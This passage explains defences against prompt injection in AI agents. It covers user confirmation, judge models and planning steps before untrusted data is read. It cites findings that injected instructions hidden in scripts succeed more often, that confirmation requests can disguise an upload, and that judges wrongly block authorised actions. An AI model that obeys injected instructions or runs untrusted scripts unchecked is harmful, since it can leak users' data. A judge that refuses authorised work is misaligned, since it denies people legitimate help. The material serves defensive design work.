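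Asking the user to confirm actions works only if the user pays attention. Opus 4.7 uploaded its notes after every change, so the user would have seen the same confirmation request repeatedly and might have approved what looked like a routine backup. Actions inside code are even easier to miss. In tests by Schmotz and colleagues, instructions that were harmful only in context succeeded 53.8% of the time as plain text and 71.8% when the attacker put them in a script, often because the agent ran the script without checking it.

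A second model could do the checking, but it may block legitimate work. The judges that Schmotz and colleagues used approved 88–99% of clean skill files and recognised most of the files with injections. Many of the judges also rejected files even when a policy authorised the action, which might be a genuine backup to a company's own server.

Other designs prevent untrusted data from determining which actions an agent takes. The system plans the steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, so a web page can supply a date or a name but can't add a step. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), which proposes a design of this kind, notes that detectors need extremely low false-alarm rates and regular retraining to keep up with new attacks. Schmotz and colleagues say that fixing actions in advance can give security guarantees, but that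 this fails when an agent must take instructions from sources other than the user. A research agent that chooses its next experiment based on the last result has a similar problem.

The designer also has to decide whether to trust the model's earlier reasoning when planning. If the planner reads decrypted blocks, a planted thought can add an upload to the plan before the restrictions apply. Planning from the user's messages alone avoids this, but the planner then can't use what the model worked out on earlier turns.
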